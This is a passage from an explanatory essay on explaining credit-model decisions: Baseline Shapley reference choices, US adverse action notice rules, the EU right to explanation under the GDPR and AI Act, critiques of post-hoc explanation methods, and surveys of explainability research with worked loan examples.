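where *D* marks the refused applicant's values and *A* the reference's. The formula swaps the applicant's value of factor 1 for the reference's, once before factor 2 has changed and once after, and averages the two effects. This is Shapley's rule with one reference profile in place of the average over all applicants, and it is called Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap. The earlier example of the AND lender and the OR lender used the same calculation, so under this procedure both lenders would send the applicant the same notice.

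Nair and colleagues tested the procedure on 50,000 simulated credit card customers. Their model refused anyone whose probability of default was above 25%. One refused applicant had a probability of 29.4%, and the favourable profile used as the reference had 1.6%. Since some of the ten features were closely related, the researchers combined the ten into five groups. The short time since the applicant's first credit product accounted for 59.4% of the difference, and recent credit inquiries for 36.2%. The researchers concluded that these were the two important factors and that the first was much more important.

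However, most of this difference has little to do with the refusal. In log-odds, the applicant was 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the approval threshold, so about 93% of the difference the procedure divided up was the gap between a very safe borrower and one who would barely have been approved. The applicant's three inquiries in the past year together contributed about 1.0. Nair and colleagues report that the effect of inquiries was mostly linear, so one fewer would probably have been enough for approval. Yet the applicant would see the age of their credit at the top of the list, and they can only wait for that to change.

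### The invented loan application as a notice

In the invented loan application, SHAP compared the applicant with the average of all applicants. Suppose the lender turns the four SHAP scores into a notice.

| Factor and score | In the notice? | Possible wording | What the applicant could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio, +0.25 | Yes | "Debt payments in relation to income" | Paying off the debt will get me the loan |
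| Short credit history, +0.12 | Yes | "Length of credit history" | I only have to wait a year or two |
| Postcode, +0.08 | Only if it was a principal reason | "Postcode" | If the lender leaves it out: where I live made no difference |
| Income, −0.03 | No | None | Earning more would not help |

Income is not on the notice because it lowered the predicted risk. But the debt ratio, which is at the top of the notice, also depends on income, so earning more would improve it. The lender could avoid this confusion by treating income and debt as one group, as Nair and colleagues do with related features.

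The postcode is the hardest case. It accounts for 0.08 of the 0.45 that counted against the applicant, or about 18%. A lender that always gives two reasons would leave it out, and would then have to argue that it was not a principal reason. The commentary does not specify how large a contribution has to be to count as one. If the lender gives three reasons, it has to disclose that it used the postcode, which might lead the applicant to suspect discrimination.

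The choice of comparison could also change the order. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a predicted risk of 0.50 or less, and applicants who only just pass also tend to have heavy debts but live in other districts.

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Debt ratio | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| Short credit history | +0.12 | +0.03 |
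| Postcode | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| Income | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Applicant's risk | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The two columns describe the same person and the same model, and the commentary allows both kinds of comparison. If each notice gave two reasons, one would list debt and credit history, and the other would list the postcode and credit history.

### What the legal setting settles

Shanklin and colleagues used the Wells Fargo procedure as a case study for their account of faithfulness measures. They asked which choices in the procedure one could justify from the notice's form, its purposes and the rules on its content.

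They think these considerations support a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with someone who barely qualified. This comparison also shows applicants where they fell short and resembles one of the methods in the commentary. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this reference, although their demonstration used a much safer one. The argument from the notice's purpose seems the strongest, since the commentary also permits a comparison with all applicants.

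A lender that compares refused applicants with people near the approval threshold still has a lot of freedom, because its choice of those people can change the leading reason for refusal. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto (also one of the Wells Fargo researchers) and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen either at random or because the model treated them most like the applicant. The leading reason differed between the two methods for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risks, while keeping the same 50 people, changed it for only about 7%.

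The table gives the main contributions, in log-odds, for one of these applicants. The researchers chose a case in which the change was especially large.

| | Random people who just passed | Similar people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Credit cards and other revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit history | +0.40 | 0.00 |

The applicant was using 53% of their available revolving credit. The random group also used 53% on average, so revolving credit did not count against the applicant in that comparison. The similar group used only 27%, but everyone in it had also made late payments. Late payments and revolving credit both raised this applicant's risk in the simulation, so a notice could truthfully list either. But a notice that gave two reasons based on the random group would leave out revolving credit.

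That notice would also mislead the applicant about their credit history. Their oldest account was more than 24 years old, which counted against them only because the researchers had built the simulation so that, among people using much of their available credit, those with short histories were less risky. A lender could lawfully write "length of credit history" without saying whether the history was too long or too short, and the applicant would surely assume that 24 years was too short.

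Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments raise them by 3 and inquiries by 2.5, each independently. B-Shap assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the credit bureau had misreported how much credit the applicant was using, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check.

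Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would not always work either. With the OR lender, it would leave both facts out of the notice. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the question open. They say that a lender using B-Shap has to justify using a factor's share of the difference to decide whether to tell the applicant about it.

In the example, the lender could list all four factors and still be within the commentary's guideline. The applicant would then be more likely to find the error, but would not learn that correcting one of the two interacting factors is enough. Listing every factor would also not help where a model uses dozens of them.

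### Current federal rules

In 2022, the CFPB stated in a circular that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It issued another circular on these notices in 2023. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the withdrawal did not affect the act or the official commentary. A lender that uses a neural network must still give accurate reasons, but it can no longer rely on the circulars for the agency's view of how the duty applies to such models.

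On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule that changes what applicants can do with a reason once they have it. The rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a lender could be liable for a practice that was neutral on its face but disproportionately harmed a protected group. The agency states in its summary on the *12 CFR Part 1002* page that the act does not recognise this kind of liability. The change took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The duty to send notices and the ban on deliberately treating people differently remain.

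In our example, an applicant who learned that the postcode had counted against them could previously have argued under Regulation B that using postcodes harmed an ethnic group. They would now have to show that the lender had treated them differently because of their ethnicity. SHAP scores are little help with that, because the postcode would get the same score whatever the lender's motive for including it.

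### The European right to an explanation

European Union law requires more explanation than American law, but for a narrower class of decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

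A mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month. The company based its refusal on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. The information CK received also suggested that her credit standing was very good, even though the assessment had led to the refusal. A Vienna court responsible for enforcing the earlier ruling asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

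The Court held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The explanation must concisely and intelligibly describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Its main purpose is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because people could not readily understand it.

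These requirements correspond closely to faithfulness and understandability, and a list of scores may fail either. "Debt 0.5, history 0.5" means that two facts had equal weight, but an applicant cannot use it to tell the AND lender from the OR lender. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) suggests that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This would be more useful than the scores because it would show applicants to either lender whether paying off the debt would have been enough. This is a suggestion, and firms may be able to meet the standard in other ways.

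The Court also ruled that a firm that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Disclosure to the authority or court allows someone other than the firm to compare the explanation with the model and check whether it is faithful.

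The judgment settles what the GDPR requires, but it is not evidence that any explanation method can meet that requirement. The Court interpreted the regulation and left the dispute to the Vienna court, without testing whether SHAP scores for the firm's model would be faithful or whether CK would have understood them. CK's experience shows that a firm can send someone an explanation that conflicts with its own decision, but not how often this happens.

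Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, including assessing people's creditworthiness, but only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 should matter most when a loan officer makes the decision with the help of a model's score.

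It has become less clear when people can start using this right. The act generally applied from August 2, 2026, but shortly before then the EU published an amending regulation, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the regulation postpones sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until those rules apply, and a court may have to decide whether that is right.

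### Whether post-hoc methods can meet these duties

Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that post-hoc methods are unsuitable for legal duties of this kind. Developers looking for a fault in their own model are in a cooperative situation, because they all want the most informative explanation. A credit refusal is adversarial, because the bank knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it and so has an incentive to give one that is hard to contest. In realistic cases, post-hoc explanations are ambiguous enough to let the bank choose one that suits it, and outsiders could not detect this.

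The loan example shows how easy this could be. A lender that wanted to keep the postcode out of its notices could compare everyone with the average applicant and give two reasons. Every number would be correct, and the method would resemble one in the official commentary. Sudjianto and Burakov's results suggest that such choices matter for many applicants. But the results show only that lenders could choose a convenient explanation, not that they do.

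Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to give a model's owner any such discretion should forbid opaque models and favour ones that people can interpret directly. This would make explanations easier to check, but the lender would still choose whom to compare the applicant with. Even in a linear model, a factor contributes nothing if the applicant and the reference have the same value for it. A lender with a transparent model could therefore keep the postcode out of a notice by choosing a reference from the applicant's district.

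Regulators could limit this freedom by specifying the comparison themselves, or by requiring lenders to register it before they see any applications, so that lenders could not tailor it to each refusal. Regulators would still have to choose a comparison group, such as a random selection of the people who just passed or only those similar to the applicant, and neither is obviously right.

Bordt and colleagues also doubt that checking explanations would help, because an examiner could at best establish that an explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner with access to the model would usually learn more by testing its decisions directly. Testing decisions suits a regulator, but it does not help an applicant whose credit record contains a mistake and who needs to know which entry to check.

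Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what people want explanations for. They may want to judge whether a decision was fair, gain some control over their circumstances, or find out whether a system harms society. Taylor argues that these aims often require explanations, including ones that give reasons, that are difficult or impossible to obtain from an automated system. Even a good case for explanations does not establish a right to them, because the benefit must also justify the burden of providing them. Taylor recommends evaluating systems by their outcomes instead.

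Outcomes are the better evidence of fairness and social harm. But Taylor also gives the example of an applicant who was refused credit because they lacked a long-term loan history, and accepts that knowing this would help the applicant protect their autonomy. Statistics about other people's loans are much less useful for that purpose.

Karlan and Kugelberg object to a general right to explanation. According to their research group, MINT, they want a more precise account of when and why explanations matter. Their objection largely does not apply to the American duty, which covers one kind of decision, has stated purposes and requires lenders to disclose only the factors they used. It applies more to the GDPR right, because that right covers many kinds of significant automated decisions, and people may want explanations of them for very different purposes.

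Whether a right to an explanation is feasible also depends on what people can demand. Nobody can yet guarantee a complete and understandable account of a large neural network. But if an applicant asks, "Would you have approved me with half the debt?", the lender can rerun its model with that change and give a true answer. The lender could reasonably limit the number of questions to discourage gaming. A right to have a few such questions answered would be narrower than a right to an explanation, and a court could enforce it by having an expert rerun the model with the same change.

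## Surveys of research and practice, and the research they call for

Lenders and regulators depend on researchers for explanation methods that work for the people affected by decisions. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers keep producing new methods without first settling what the methods are for. They support this with a survey of published papers and a survey of people who have used the methods.

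### What researchers publish

The first survey used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. The papers came from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, although the detailed results also include one conference from 2025. Of the papers, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. Only 11% formally defined their goal, and 11% included a user study.

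The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, or 88%. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be from about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for rare categories. If the language model were wrong 12% of the time on every question, it would report user studies in 12% of papers even if none had one. The two figures of 11% are therefore rough, but errors of this size could not explain the gap between them and the 77%.

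The language model recorded only what papers claim, so the 56% does not show that the tests of faithfulness were good. The question about definitions covered only whether a paper claims to define interpretability or explainability mathematically, so a paper that precisely defined "the smallest change that reverses a decision" might have received a no.

Only about a quarter of the papers were presented as mainly about post-hoc methods, so the figures for those papers alone might differ. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The researchers applied the same questions to papers from a computer vision conference and a language technology conference, and about one in five at each included a user study.

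### What people who use the methods report

For the second survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners, all of whom had used post-hoc methods, about a recent project. Fifteen (44.1%) had found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users, and the same number had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Yet 26, about three quarters, said the methods had helped at least moderately.

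These answers are compatible because people can benefit from an explanation without being able to judge it. For example, an explanation can give developers a clue to test. Eighteen respondents wanted to debug or improve a model. But 20 wanted to understand patterns in their data, and they face a greater risk because even a faithful score can mislead people about the world, as with the −20 for age in the blood pressure example.

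Respondents most often checked explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Fifteen had done this, while 12 had used a quantitative measure and four had run a user study. Eight had not checked correctness, and five of those assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations.

The 34 respondents were not a random sample. Twenty-four worked in academia and only six in industry, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share of users who do not know how to check quality could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations that they misunderstood.

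Nine other respondents had used only models that people can interpret directly. All nine said this had helped at least moderately, but three still had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Nine people are too small a sample for a firm conclusion, but their answers suggest that using a transparent model does not remove the difficulty of communicating results.

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) found similar difficulties in older interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations, reported in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. Engineers and data scientists mostly used explanations to check their own models, and few explanations reached the people affected. One firm used Shapley values to explain credit-risk models for financial institutions. Risk analysts reviewed the scores before a model went into use, and customer support staff could consult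 them as percentages, such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Applicants did not yet see these explanations, though the firm hoped to show them eventually.

In the invented loan application, the same format would show debt as 52% of the decision, because its score of 0.25 is 52% of the four scores' combined size of 0.48. This sounds much more like a reason than "+0.25" does, but it leaves out the comparison with an average applicant.

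Bhatt and colleagues also list how organisations evaluated their explanations. In three of eight examples, including one intended for loan officers, the criterion was completeness. Any other set of scores with the same total would also satisfy this criterion.

These interviews describe practice before today's language models existed. In the 2026 survey, ten of the 34 respondents included non-experts in their intended audience. Explanations may therefore reach more people than in 2019, but the samples are too different to show a trend.

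### Making claims that someone could refute

Moshkovitz and colleagues identify four challenges for research. Researchers need to define what an explanation is for, specify what properties it must have, evaluate it for a particular task and audience, and connect it to something people can do. They turn these into a checklist of five questions about any new paper:

- Does it precisely define its aim?
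- Could an experiment refute its main claim?
- Does it test faithfulness in a way that suits the aim?
- Does it describe a concrete use?
- Does it test the method with people in the intended setting?

The second question is the most relevant to the gap between evidence and interpretation. The claim "these scores show which facts mattered" is almost impossible to refute, because "mattered" can mean so many things. Checking a single applicant could refute a more specific claim, such as "without any one of these facts, the model would have approved the loan."

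In their agenda, Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to treat an automatic score, such as a faithfulness measure, as a hypothesis and test whether it predicts how well people perform a specific task. Colin and colleagues found that a common faithfulness score did not predict how useful heatmaps were to people. If researchers found a score that did, for even one important task, developers could use it to compare methods without running a new experiment with people each time. Finding one would also be a better sign of progress than a repeat of the literature survey in a few years that showed more papers with definitions and user studies, because researchers could add a definition that plays no part in their work.

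In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal account of the joint paper, Srinivas (2026) hopes for an explanation benchmark like ImageNet, the image classification challenge on which better results counted as progress for all of computer vision. This seems unlikely to work for explanations meant to help people, because a developer and a refused applicant need such different things. The joint paper advises against a universal benchmark for tests with people.

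The fourth challenge is connecting explanations to action, which depends on what each person can change. A developer can retrain a model, while a medical expert may only be allowed to set safety limits on its use. Moshkovitz and colleagues think most methods reveal something about a model without specifying who could use the information or what they could change with it.

### What an explanation is worth to an applicant

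Other researchers propose a way to calculate whether an explanation is useful. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, want anyone who proposes a method to name a decision that it should improve and describe how people would use it to decide better. They define a decision problem by the available actions *a*, the unknown state of the world *s*, the probability of each state, and a score *u*(*a*, *s*) for how well each action turns out in each state. If *V* is the information a person receives, the best average score anyone could achieve with it is

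$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

The value of the information is *R_V* minus the best average score without it.

They give the example of a refused loan applicant who looks for a change that would reverse the decision, and they score a change by how close it brings the model's output to the desired one. This score leaves out the burden the change would place on the applicant. The example of the two lenders shows what happens when we include that burden.

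Suppose an applicant has high debt and a short credit history, and the lender is equally likely to use the AND rule or the OR rule. The applicant doesn't know which it uses. The loan is worth £1,000 to the applicant, and clearing the debt early would cost £600 in fees and lost savings. The applicant can clear the debt and reapply, or do nothing. Clearing the debt gains the applicant £400 if the lender uses the AND rule and loses £600 if it uses the OR rule.

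| What the applicant receives and does | AND lender | OR lender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation; does nothing | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| SHAP scores; recognises that they fit both rules and does nothing | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| SHAP scores; takes them as advice to clear the debt | +£400 | −£600 | −£100 |
| A true answer to "Would you approve me without the debt?"; acts on it | +£400 | £0 | +£200 |

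The answer to the applicant's question is worth £200, but the SHAP scores are worth nothing for this decision, even to a perfectly rational applicant, because they are the same for both lenders. They have negative value for an applicant who misreads them.

The calculation can also show that an explanation is hardly needed. If clearing the debt cost only £100, the applicant should clear it even without knowing the rule, for an average gain of £400. Knowing the rule would raise the average gain to £450, so the explanation would be worth only £50.

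In practice, a lender has one model, which would accept some refused applicants if they had no debts, but not others. The lender could find the share who would be accepted by rerunning the model with their debts removed, and use that share in place of the even odds assumed here. It would have to ask applicants about their costs. To judge a proposed letter by this standard, researchers could give it to applicants, record what they decide to do, and calculate how much better off they would be than applicants who received no explanation.

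Hullman and colleagues recommend checking, before any such experiment, whether information about individual cases could improve the decision much and whether it would add anything to what people already consider when they decide without help. They reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, where both checks suggested that explanations could help. LIME's highlights raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and similar examples raised it by 8. With product reviews, where explanations added little to people's own judgments, no type of explanation raised accuracy by more than one percentage point. Researchers could have predicted this from a small pilot without explanations.

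The hotel reviews also show a weakness of the approach. Highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, and the difference between that and LIME's 10-point gain could be due to chance. As Jacovi and Goldberg warned, a good result on a task does not replace a test of faithfulness.

A benchmark can also leave out things people care about. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined a loan officer who learns that a model rejected someone because being transgender made their job less secure. The officer might approve the loan on principle, which could count as a worse decision if the benchmark measures only repayment. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem may be misspecified. The applicant who asks why may also be looking for grounds to complain, and the £200 in the example does not include the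 value of finding them.

### One explanation for several readers

Hullman and colleagues start from one decision. In 2018, by contrast, Preece and colleagues proposed a single explanation with three linked layers, in which developers, users and people concerned with ethics would each see the parts they need.

| Layer | What it should show | Example: a system that identifies wildlife |
|---|---|---|
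| Traceability | How the output came from the model's internal states | A heatmap for the classification "gorilla" |
| Justification | That the model relied on sensible features in this case | Labels showing that the highlighted parts are features of a gorilla |
| Assurance | That the system behaves properly in general | Cases showing that it does not classify people as gorillas |

The layers address different parts of the gap, so each needs its own test. Sanity checks and planted features could show whether the first layer is faithful. A test of semantic match could check the interpretation in the second. Testing the third would require counting mistakes on new pictures. A few reassuring examples are weak evidence because a developer could have selected them, and even if there were no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen photographs of people, the error rate could still be about 1%.

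The proposal's main attraction is that its layers are linked, so a reassuring sentence for a patient has to rest on the same evidence as the developer's trace. But Preece and colleagues do not specify how to verify the links. Traceability is also more than some questions require. SHAP uses a model's outputs, so a lender with only SHAP scores would have nothing to put in the first layer, but could still find out whether the model would have approved the applicant without the debt.

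### Whose purposes an explanation should serve

Different readers may also want incompatible things from an explanation. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) argue that whether an explanation is good depends on the goal, the person and the context. They describe a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, the picture the person already has of how something works. Taken alone, this standard could be met by explanations that just confirm what people believe, but unfaithfulness comes first on their list of seven faults. An explanation can also be irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, unnecessary, cherry-picked, or too revealing.

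Their credit examples show why context alone can't determine what a good explanation is. They fault a lender for listing 100 important features to a rejected applicant who needed to know only that an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval. But they also say that the explanation "If your income were higher than $3,000 ..." reveals too much, because it discloses the bank's threshold. Applicants want this kind of statement. Research on context can clarify what each side would lose, but someone still has to decide whether the bank's interest in secrecy outweighs the applicant's interest in knowing.

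Martens and colleagues call for research on how often each fault occurs and how much harm it does. An auditor could take a random sample of the letters lenders have sent, rerun the models, and count how many letters name a factor the model did not use or leave out one that would have reversed the decision. Repeating the audit would show whether a new method or rule had reduced these faults. Such audits would fill a gap, because most of the evidence so far comes from constructed examples, public datasets and online experiments, but they would require access that lenders may not want to give. Martens and colleagues also support requiring developers to disclose the risks of their explanations to regulators in advance, so that the burden does not fall on applicants.

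In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) suggest that people who have to design an explanation now ask who needs it, what they need explained, and how to deliver it. They recommend counterfactuals for people affected by decisions, and feature attributions mainly for developers and auditors. These pairings are reasonable, but researchers still need to test them with each group.

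These proposals all concern what explanations are for and how to evaluate them. They complement technical ideas, such as training models to be explainable or treating the results of post-hoc methods as statistics.

### Whether methods should come before foundations

Some researchers would object that this agenda wrongly puts theory before methods, since useful methods in machine learning have often come first. Engineers built deep neural networks that worked long before anyone could explain why, and requiring a theory first might have slowed that work. Explanation methods might develop this way too, and practitioners benefit from quick results in the meantime.

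Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress. Predictions became measurably more accurate, so researchers could discard ideas that did not work. Explanation methods have no comparable signal. They expect more methods to increase the confusion, but they do not call for a pause in developing them. They mainly criticize methods that are claimed to help people, not research into how neural networks work.

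The reply is convincing for methods meant for applicants and patients, where nobody finds out if an explanation was wrong. It is weaker for developers, who often get evidence of whether an explanation was right. When LIME highlighted "Posting" and heatmaps highlighted the markers on chest X-rays, researchers could test whether the model was relying on these features and find a real fault. The two surveys also can't show that missing foundations keep explanations from being useful, because they record only that definitions are rare and that users have certain difficulties.

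Researchers can also measure progress without agreeing on a general definition of explanation. The calculation for the two lenders needed only a decision, its costs and the probability of each rule. If researchers fixed those in advance, they could keep inventing methods and discard any that left applicants no better off.
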